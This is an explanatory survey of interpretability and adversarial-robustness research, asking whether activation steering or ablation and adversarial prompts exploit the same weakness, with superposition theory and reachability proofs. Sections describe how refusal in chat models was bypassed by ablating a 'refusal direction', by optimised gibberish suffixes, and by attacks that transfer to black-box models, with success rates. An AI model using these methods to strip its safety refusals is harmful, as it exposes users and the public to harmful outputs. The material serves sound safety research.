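# Activation interventions and adversarial vulnerability: do they reveal the same weakness?

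## Activations, interventions and adversarial inputs

Activation interventions and adversarial inputs can both change a trained neural network's output without retraining it. An activation intervention changes the numbers the network computes between input and output. An adversarial input changes what goes into the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. Researchers use interventions mainly to learn how a network works and adversarial inputs mainly to learn how it fails. A small change of either kind can flip the output, which raises the question of whether both expose the same weakness.

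Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) got past this refusal in two ways. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they subtracted one vector from the internal activations of Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the share of harmful requests that drew a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, a smaller open model, they left the internals alone and added a string of mostly meaningless text to the request. Do the two methods exploit the same weakness? If they do, a developer who repairs it internally should also get some protection against hostile prompts, and a researcher who publishes an internal finding may be showing attackers what to target. If the weaknesses are separate, we may learn little about one from progress on the other.

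### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3 8B the list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a change to it is an arrow from one point to another.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers work by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running total, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token by itself. If x is the stream when it enters a layer, then

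x (next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output.

What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds halfway up can therefore reach every layer above. Elhage and colleagues also point out that no single entry in the list has special status: rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model behaves exactly as before. So researchers look for meaning in directions and not in individual numbers. The usual working assumption, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it, is

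h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where h is the activation, each v is the direction of one feature (being in French, say) and each a is the amount of that feature in the input.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another:

h′ = h(other run).

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark, since nothing else differed between the prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate activations that carry information about the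 language.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a researcher who only knocks out components one at a time will miss both.

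Steering adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a number α:

h′ = h + αv.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gives a harmless example from three small open models. He first used patching to find the layers where good news had the most effect. He then averaged the difference in activations between prompts reporting good news, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", and neutral prompts on the same subject. Adding the resulting vector to sentences with no emotional content, such as one about borrowing a library book, made words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" more likely to come next.

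Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains along one direction. With r a vector of length one,

h′ = h − (r · h) r,

where r · h measures how far h extends along r. A two-dimensional case shows how this differs from steering. Let r = (1, 0). Ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) and leaves (0, 4) alone. Steering with −3r also turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), but it pushes (0, 4) out to (−3, 4), where there was nothing to remove. Arditi and colleagues measured the same effect in Llama-3 8B. Subtraction and ablation suppressed refusal equally well, but subtraction raised the model's prediction loss on its own ordinary text from 0.195 to 0.441, and ablation only to 0.213.

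The vector in their experiments was the refusal direction, which is a difference of means:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests),

rescaled to length one for ablation. They computed a set of candidates and kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and best produced it when added. With the vector added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The selection step means that the direction earned its name by its effect on outputs, and Arditi and colleagues allow that it may really represent something like "harm" or "danger". Speaking of *the* refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

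### Why intervene at all

A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, can show that a certain activation pattern appears whenever a model refuses, but it can't show that the pattern causes the refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that causes both, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that splits activations into many features with few active at once, has the same limit because it finds candidate features without proving that the model uses them.

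An intervention removes this ambiguity because the researcher, rather than the input, sets the activation. The rest of the computation runs as usual, so if refusals change, the change to the activation caused it. For Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment supports only the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding carries over to new jailbreaks. Anyone arguing for a single weakness has to show that it does carry over.

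A further worry is that an intervention may put the network into a state it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common methods push activations away from the values that natural inputs produce. This is often harmless, since the shift may not affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant, so that the network produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. How often this happens seems to depend on the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, but in about 30% of one method's successful interventions on one task in the newer Qwen2.5-7B.

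### Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and access

For image classifiers the definition of an adversarial example is exact. Take a classifier f and an input x. The altered input x′ is adversarial if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

while the true class stays the same, so that a person would still label the picture correctly. The first condition confines x′ to a small ball of radius ε around x; depending on how one measures distance, ε may cap the change to any single pixel or the size of the change overall.

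Attacks on language models rarely have a size limit like the ε used for image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. A jailbreak has no ε and may bury a request in paragraphs of new text. The harmful request stays fixed, roughly as the true class stays fixed for an image. The comparison between a small internal change and a "small" input change is therefore looser for chat models than for image classifiers.

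Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted output. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used both a phrase search and a model-based judge. They show that the search makes mistakes because some replies contain no refusal phrase but nothing harmful either, while others include a refusal phrase and then comply. Rates also change with the number of tries allowed per request and with the model's settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities. Jailbreaks and interventions are therefore best compared within one study, using the same judge.

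NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system, from full knowledge in a white-box attack to little or none beyond the ability to send queries in a black-box attack. For activation interventions, the relevant distinction is narrower. White-box access means being able to read and change a model's internals, while black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. Every activation intervention needs white-box access. Delivering a jailbreak needs only black-box access, although finding one may take more. The odd text that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B, for example, was found by an optimisation that used the model's own gradients. Attackers can also develop a prompt on a model whose internals they can access, then try it on one whose internals they can't.

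### Three readings of "the same weakness"

The claim that interventions and adversarial inputs expose the same weakness can mean that they push activations in the same directions, that they produce the same internal states, or that they succeed against the same models. The evidence can be good for one of these and poor for another.

Adversarial inputs and interventions may exploit the same directions, such as the refusal direction. If so, when an adversarial input changes the activation from h to h′, the shift h′ − h runs along one of those directions. Cosine similarity measures the overlap. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is well beyond chance but accounts for only 1% of the shift's squared length. Real activations also favour some directions over others, which makes chance overlap larger than this calculation implies,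 so a control such as random text of equal length is a better baseline. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that jailbreak prefixes moved the activations of harmful requests towards the region of harmless ones, which supports the hypothesis but is only a correlation. A stronger test is to push the activations back along the direction and see whether refusal returns. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ran that test on a jailbreak that supplies the opening of the model's reply, and steering along its refusal direction restored refusal in 0% of cases at every strength. This result counts against the hypothesis for that attack and that direction, but doesn't settle the question for other attacks.

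**Same states.** A more demanding claim is that prompts can produce the same activations as steering. An activation is a reachable state if some actual prompt produces it with no intervention. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that steered activations are almost never reachable if an exact match is required. Finding a prompt whose activations match the steered ones at every token would support the claim, while a thorough search that found only distant candidates would count against it. Much depends on how close the match must be, because later layers may treat two slightly different states alike. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an argument that prompting is itself a form of activation steering, made by Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained interventions that approximate the effects of prompts. Their work shows that interventions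 can imitate prompts, but attackers without white-box access need a prompt that imitates the intervention.

One version of the claim is only that models that are easily changed by activation interventions are also easily manipulated by adversarial prompts, regardless of the internal details. Evidence for this would be a correlation across many models, or a training method that makes a model more resistant to internal changes and also lowers its jailbreak rate. The claim would fail if models' rankings on the two vulnerabilities were unrelated, or if reducing one vulnerability left the other unchanged. Even a strong correlation would not establish a shared mechanism, since careless safety training could make a model weak in both ways for separate reasons.

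Such a comparison can depend on whether the models are given a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from two models and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With each model's default system prompt, the intervention succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 79.2% on Qwen 7B. Adversarial suffixes optimised for each request succeeded 34.5% and 79.5% of the time, so Llama appeared more robust to both methods. Without the system prompt, Llama lost its advantage against the intervention, which succeeded 79.9% of the time on Llama and 74.8% on Qwen.

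## Theory: why small changes can flip an output

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so some features must share dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trace adversarial inputs to this sharing. In a model small enough to solve by hand, the most damaging input change and the smallest effective activation intervention both come from the same vector, which is direct theoretical support for a single weakness. The calculation is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear how much of the result holds in models too complex to solve this way.

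### Superposition and interference

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a 4,096-dimensional space for only 4,096. But if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data to test whether they would use this extra room. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense (active in nearly every input), the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

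This is superposition: storing more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. The price is interference. Let each feature direction v have length one and let a be the amount of that feature in the input. Projecting the activation h on the direction of feature j then gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. Ideally the readout would be aⱼ alone. The sum is the interference, and it stays small on ordinary inputs because most of the aᵢ are zero. A network can also learn a threshold that filters out small false readings.

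Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an attacker can choose a combination of features whose negligible contributions add up to a large one. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap a target feature with a cosine of 0.03. Raising one of them by 1 moves the target's readout by 0.03. Spreading a change of the same total length evenly over all 1,000 raises each by only 0.032 but moves the readout by 0.95, almost as much as raising the target itself by 1. To a person, such a change would look like faint noise across a thousand unrelated features.

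Some overlap between token directions is unavoidable in current models. Llama-3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, as Stevinson and colleagues note, so the directions for different tokens cannot all be perpendicular. This does not establish whether the overlaps affect any particular behaviour.

### The cheapest push

Take a network with one linear layer in and one linear layer out. The encoder W turns an input x into an activation h = Wx, and the score of class c is w_c · h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads evidence for that class. Class 1 currently leads class 2. Define

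n = w₂ − w₁.

The two classes have equal scores wherever n · h = 0, so n is normal (perpendicular) to the decision boundary.

An intervention that adds Δh to the activation reduces class 1's lead by n · Δh. Among all changes of a given length, the dot product is largest when Δh points along n (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The smallest intervention that produces a tie therefore has length

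lead / ‖n‖.

An attacker who can only change the input by δ moves the activation by Wδ, which reduces the lead by n · Wδ. Moving the matrix to the other side of the product gives (Wᵀn) · δ, where Wᵀ is the transpose of the encoder. The same inequality now says that δ should point along Wᵀn, and that the smallest input change has length

lead / ‖Wᵀn‖.

Stevinson and colleagues prove this result for their model. Component i of Wᵀn is vᵢ · n, the overlap between input feature i and the boundary normal. The best attack therefore changes every feature in proportion to that overlap, whether or not the feature is related to either class.

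For example, three features can share a plane, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). Each class's score is the projection of h on the direction of its one feature. The input (1, 0.8, 0) gives h = (1, 0.8), so class 1 leads class 2 by 0.2. The normal to the boundary between these classes is n = (−1, 1), which has length 1.414, so the smallest activation change that ties them has length 0.2 / 1.414 = 0.141. The overlaps of n with the three feature directions are Wᵀn = (−1, 1, 1.4), which has length 1.99, so the smallest input change that ties them has length 0.2 / 1.99 = 0.101.

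| Change | Input | Activation h | Score, class 1 | Score, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.8, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Smallest activation change | (1, 0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Smallest input change | (0.949, 0.851, 0.071) | (0.907, 0.907) | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Third feature alone | (1, 0.8, 0.15) | (0.91, 0.92) | 0.910 | 0.920 |

The smallest input change that flips the answer alters the third feature most, even though that feature is evidence for neither class 1 nor class 2. Raising that feature alone to 0.15 flips the answer to class 2, although the input still contains 1 unit of evidence for class 1 and 0.8 for class 2. Without the third feature, the smallest change would have length 0.141 and would leave both classes with 0.9 units of evidence, so neither answer would be a mistake.

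(The input change is shorter than the activation change only because the two lengths are in different units. An input change of 0.101 moves the activation by 0.142 here.)

In this example, the attack and the intervention use nearly the same direction. The attack moves the activation along WWᵀn, which has a cosine of 0.998 with the intervention's direction n, because the encoder writes about equally strongly in all directions of the plane. If it barely wrote along the second axis, the cosine could drop to about 0.7, and the attack would move the activation mostly along the first axis. The example also meets a stricter test, that the resulting activations match, since the input (0.9, 0.9, 0) produces exactly the same activation as the intervention. This match depends on the encoder being able to reach every point of the plane.

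The derivation holds for any linear encoder, with or without superposition. For small changes, it also holds for any smooth network, with W replaced by the matrix of local slopes. The shared vector n follows from ordinary calculus. Superposition explains why Wᵀn has large entries for irrelevant features, and hence why an input change can flip the model's answer without changing the correct answer.

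### Tests in small networks

To test the prediction, Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which the correct answer can always be computed. Each input lists evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network passes the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes and still gets more than 95% of answers right. An attack counted as successful only if the network's answer changed while the correct label stayed the same. A standard gradient-based search found attacks whose cosine with the predicted direction was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

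These cosines are unsurprising, because the gradient of the lead in a linear network is Wᵀn, and a search that follows gradients will almost inevitably move in that direction. Searches without access to gradients also found the direction, though less precisely, which is more informative. With 90 classes, a method that estimates gradients from outputs reached a cosine of 0.79, and one that tries random changes and keeps those that help reached 0.55.

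The experiments that removed superposition are stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts yielded no adversarial examples at any size tested. Another experiment kept the bottleneck at two dimensions and added classes. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. A further variant forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others while the rest overlapped, and attacks among the rest did not affect that class's inputs.

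The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If v₃ in the worked example were (0.71, 0.71), three features would still share two dimensions, but the third would have no overlap with n. Increasing it would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. We therefore can't predict which attack will work from the number of features per dimension.

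This geometry also gives an explanation for transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. Rotating every direction inside a network by the same rotation Q preserves all the dot products, so the best input change stays the same, but the normal n becomes Qn. An adversarial input can therefore carry over between two models whose internal coordinates look entirely different, while a steering vector copied from one to the other would point the wrong way. This gives inputs an advantage over interventions for an attacker with only black-box access.

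To check this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how features occurred together in the training data and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When features occurred independently, each network learned its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised transfer to 33%. When a pattern linked all the features in a cycle, every network learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

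Gorton and Lewis used a different toy model, a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them, to test for causation in both directions. They trained 30 copies on data of increasing sparsity, which increases superposition, and the copies with more superposition were more vulnerable. They then trained new copies partly on adversarial inputs. These became more robust and also represented fewer features per dimension, with about half the average interference of the ordinary copies. Two irregularities suggest that a single measure of superposition misses something that affects vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features arranged themselves in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

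### Image classifiers

Real classifiers have many layers between pixels and scores, so the formula for δ no longer applies exactly. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether it still holds approximately in vision transformers trained on standard sets of small pictures, with an artificial bottleneck just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel change pushed each class's score up or down, and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and the boundary normal. They left out the two competing classes, where agreement would have been automatic. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the pixel change also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

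For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened from two dimensions to ten. For 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the bottleneck widened from 20 dimensions to 100. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed the same trend on the ten-class set while its ordinary accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so poor classification at narrow widths can't fully explain the trend. The effect can also appear without an artificial bottleneck. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

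So interference in the last layer can predict the shape of an attack, but it is much worse at predicting whether the attack succeeds. On the ten-class set, accuracy under attack was 11.5% at the narrowest bottleneck and 13.8% at the widest, while accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But the figures also show that reducing superposition in the last layer added almost no robustness. The remaining vulnerability may come from superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, or from something else.

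The shared arrangement of classes also disappeared in a better model. When the researchers started with a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million images, accuracy on the ten-class set was close to 100%, and the classes spread out evenly, in a different order each time. If strong models generally do this, the simple account of transfer may not apply to their final layers.

In ResNet18, a smaller convolutional classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test whether changing robustness affects superposition, but not the reverse. Adversarial training can adjust robustness, but nobody has a method for adjusting superposition in a real network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and treated a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. More robust models had lower error at a given number of active features.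 They say they can think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail in its input, which could make its activations simpler to reconstruct regardless of the angles between features.

Their autoencoders also found more features active on attacked images. In the last layer, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because a weaker attack raised the average only to 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might spread any unfamiliar activation over many features.

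Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary. Another possible explanation is that classifiers pick up patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. The best evidence for this is a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one network, labelled each image with the wrong class that the alteration had produced, and trained a new network on them. The new network then classified ordinary images correctly. If the alterations were noise that happened to affect one network's overlapping features, the new network should have learned little from them. Gorton and Lewis reply that the alterations contain interfering combinations of features, and that these combinations are useful in their own right. That is possible, but it makes the two explanations more alike, since useful combinations that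 people can't see are roughly what the other explanation proposes.

### Counting dimensions

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attributes adversarial vulnerability to the mismatch between the size of the space the attacker controls and the size of the space of outcomes, without mentioning features. An image classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers and chooses among perhaps 1,000 classes. On this account, because there are so many more input dimensions than classes, the regions belonging to different classes nearly all touch each other somewhere close to any given image, so an attacker can find a small change that moves the image into another class.

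In a language model, researchers can vary both how many activations they change and how many output tokens they try to control. Fort searched for changes to the activations of a text's first few tokens that would force the model to continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence he could force grew in proportion to the number of activations he controlled. In one Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the activations of a single token was enough to control more than 100 tokens of output.

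Fort then converted the activations and the output tokens to bits. In the smallest Pythia model, one token's activation has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Controlling this activation could determine 24.2 output tokens, each worth about 15.6 bits because the vocabulary has some 50,000 entries. Dividing 8,192 by 24.2 × 15.6 gives 21.7 bits of input control for each bit of output. Fort puts the range for the Pythia family at roughly 16 to 25, across models that differ forty-fold in size. The figure is less stable outside that family, at 29 for a tiny model trained on children's stories and 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1.

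This study is unusual in comparing an attack on activations with an attack on inputs in the same model and on the same task. Replacing input tokens was about 200 times weaker per token, since it took around eight replaced tokens to dictate one output token. But a token carries far fewer bits than an activation. For each bit of output, the attacker had to control 8.3 bits in the token attack and 21.7 in the activation attack. Fort considers these figures, which differ by a factor of 2.6, close agreement for such a crude theory. In his interpretation, the two attacks exploit the same kind of vulnerability and differ mainly in how much they let the attacker change.

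The agreement depends on a guess about how many of the sixteen bits in each activation affect the model. If only six did, the figure for activations would drop to about 8 and match the figure for tokens, but if twelve did, a roughly twofold gap would remain. A larger problem for explaining the effect of small changes is that Fort did not limit the size of his. He measured how much output an attacker can dictate with complete freedom over a few activations, not the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Counting dimensions also can't predict which direction will work, so it doesn't compete with the superposition account's most precise predictions.

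### Do directions have fixed meanings?

Every calculation with v₁, v₂ and v₃ assumed that a direction means the same thing at any strength and that the effects of two directions add. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments on common language models in which both assumptions fail. Hewitt trained one steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment at one of them. He also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one.

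One objection is that Hewitt deliberately searched for unusual vectors. Gradient descent can probably find a vector that does almost anything, and the model may never use such a vector on its own. Hewitt answers that a difference of two averages, the usual recipe for a steering vector, is odd too, and that trained vectors steer better. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction between natural and unnatural vectors matters to define "natural" precisely. That request is reasonable, but a vector built to be a counterexample doesn't show how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way.

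Part of the effect can arise even in a model whose scores are linear throughout. In the worked example, adding α(−1, 1) pushes the activation along n, and class 2 takes the lead at α = 0.1. But class 3's direction overlaps n even more than class 2's does, so class 3 wins from α = 1.9 onwards. The same direction therefore produces different outputs at different strengths. Combining two pushes can also produce a class that neither push was aimed at. If the directions for classes 1 and 2 are perpendicular and class 3's lies halfway between them, equal pushes towards classes 1 and 2 add up to a win for class 3. Competition between classes is unlikely to explain everything Hewitt found, because his tasks mostly need not compete for a single output.

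The theory still mostly holds for small changes, because it needs only the slope at one point. Problems arise when researchers find a direction by averaging over many prompts, apply it at a large strength, and treat the result as a measurement of the nearby boundary, as most steering experiments do. The refusal direction is such an average, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it lines up with the boundary normal for a given request.

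A second challenge is to superposition itself. The idea caught on partly because individual neurons, the hidden units of a network's MLP layers, often seemed to respond to unrelated things, as they would if the network had packed several features together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence. The circuit he and a colleague had first presented as superposition came from an image model that appeared to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. When he re-examined it, he found that no later part of the network uses the combination. He also retrained the model's architecture with ordinary modern improvements, at sizes spanning a factor of 300. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several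 for particular kinds, but they did not pack unrelated concepts together.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how "one job" is defined. Two other papers support the idea. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

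How sparse the active neurons are depends on whether one counts their share or their number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the Goodfire essay, reports that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in one model's active expert blocks raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number needed grew about twenty-fold. Larger models seem to use more neurons at once, which leaves plenty of room for interference if those neurons' outputs overlap.

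The superposition account is mostly about the residual stream, so clean neurons are not a serious problem for it. Stevinson and colleagues designed their bottleneck to imitate that stream, and *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that there is compression in the stream but little in the neurons. The geometry supports this argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. A transformer has many times more neurons than its stream has dimensions, so those vectors must overlap even if every neuron has a single, perfectly clear job. The neuron findings do undermine the assumption that networks compress unrelated features together whenever they run short of space, which is how interference arises in the toy models. If real networks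 mostly merge related concepts, the overlaps an attacker can use may be fewer, or more meaningful to a human reader, than the toy models suggest.

### From toys to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy models that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and that caution still applies. A toy model can prove that a mechanism is possible and show what it would look like, but not how much of a large model's vulnerability comes from it. Measuring that would require reducing superposition in a large model while keeping everything else the same, and no one knows how to do this. Training a language model to withstand perturbed activations is a different experiment, because it changes robustness directly without controlling how the geometry changes.

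Some evidence from real language models suggests that angles between features matter. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong without testing the combinations. For instance, they measured the directions for a fact and a language separately, then used the angle between them to predict whether the model could recall the fact in that language. The model tended to succeed when the directions were nearly perpendicular and fail when they were close, both in this test and on questions that required two steps of reasoning. Despite the paper's title, these errors arose without an attacker, and the angles may partly reflect something else, such as how often the training text combined the two concepts. Still, the finding makes it more plausible that interference matters outside toy models.

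The theory also helps interpret measurements inside an attacked model. Let g be the direction in activation space that most quickly turns refusal into compliance for a particular request. Any small input change that moves the model towards compliance through that activation must shift the activation at least partly along g. A positive cosine between the shift and g is therefore expected. The size of the cosine is informative, as is whether g resembles a direction that researchers found in another way, such as the refusal direction.

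The comparison is looser still for jailbreaks. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't take an arbitrarily small step along Wᵀn and can only make changes the vocabulary allows. The slope at the original request may also be of little use after a few hundred more tokens. The jailbreaks most like the third feature in the worked example are meaningless strings found by optimisation, such as the one that got Qwen 1.8B to comply. Such a string provides no evidence that the request is acceptable, but it affects the model as if it did. A prompt that wraps a request in a plausible story may work quite differently. The model may represent the story accurately and comply because its training never taught it to refuse in that setting, in which case perfectly perpendicular features would not have helped.

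## Theory: whether a prompt can produce the states that steering creates

In the three-feature network above, the input (0.9, 0.9, 0) produced exactly the same activation as the intervention. This was possible because each input feature could take any value. A prompt is made of tokens from a fixed list, and no token lies 3% of the way from one word to another, whereas a researcher steering a model can add any vector at any strength. Mishra and colleagues prove that, because of this difference, almost no steered state has a prompt that reproduces it exactly. They conclude that success at steering a model is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. The theorem is convincing, but its implications depend on how exact the match has to be.

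### Why an exact match has probability zero

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it accepts only finitely many prompts. The states they produce at a given layer are separate points in a continuous space, and Mishra and colleagues call everything between them holes. (They argue from the fact that prompts are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. That isn't quite enough, because fractions are countable too and still come arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. The length limit is what keeps the reachable states apart.)

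The result is nearly obvious for a random steering vector, because only finitely many vectors lead from one reachable state to another, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. But real steering vectors aren't random. The refusal direction is a difference of mean activations, so it depends on the same weights as the reachable states, and this dependence could in principle make it equal to one of those vectors.

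To rule that out, the proof extends an argument by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who showed that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation. Let r(s; θ) be the activation that prompt s produces in a model with weights θ. For two prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two activations coincide. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough to make h a real-analytic function of the weights, one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, as sin x is zero only at separate points. It is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights at which the activations differ, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. Random initial weights then have no chance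 of producing a coincidence, and they prove that any finite number of training steps preserves this.

For steering, the function becomes

g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ) − v(θ)‖²,

where v(θ) is the steering vector. A difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, so g is real-analytic too, and again one setting of the weights with g above zero is enough. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for every pair of prompts. They assume that the prompts behind the two means are not all of one length, and that there is no position at which every prompt in a set has the same token. Chat models break the second assumption as written, because their templates begin and end every prompt with the same tokens. The damage is probably slight, since a token that both sets share contributes equally to both means and cancels in the difference.

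Someone could also force a match by choosing the vector r(s′) − r(s). Adding it at one token turns the state of s into that of s′, which is activation patching. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a match almost surely breaks at the next token. Steering adds the same vector at every token, so the match could last only if the states of the two prompts differed by exactly that vector at both tokens.

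"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of a model's initial weights. An engineer could deliberately build a model with coincidences, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorems cover only the addition of a vector, so directional ablation would need its own proof. The result would probably be the same, because ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to exactly zero, and a natural activation is very unlikely to have a component of exactly zero there.

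### Searching for a matching prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned their theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activation at the first token depends only on that token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that activation, then keeps the token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

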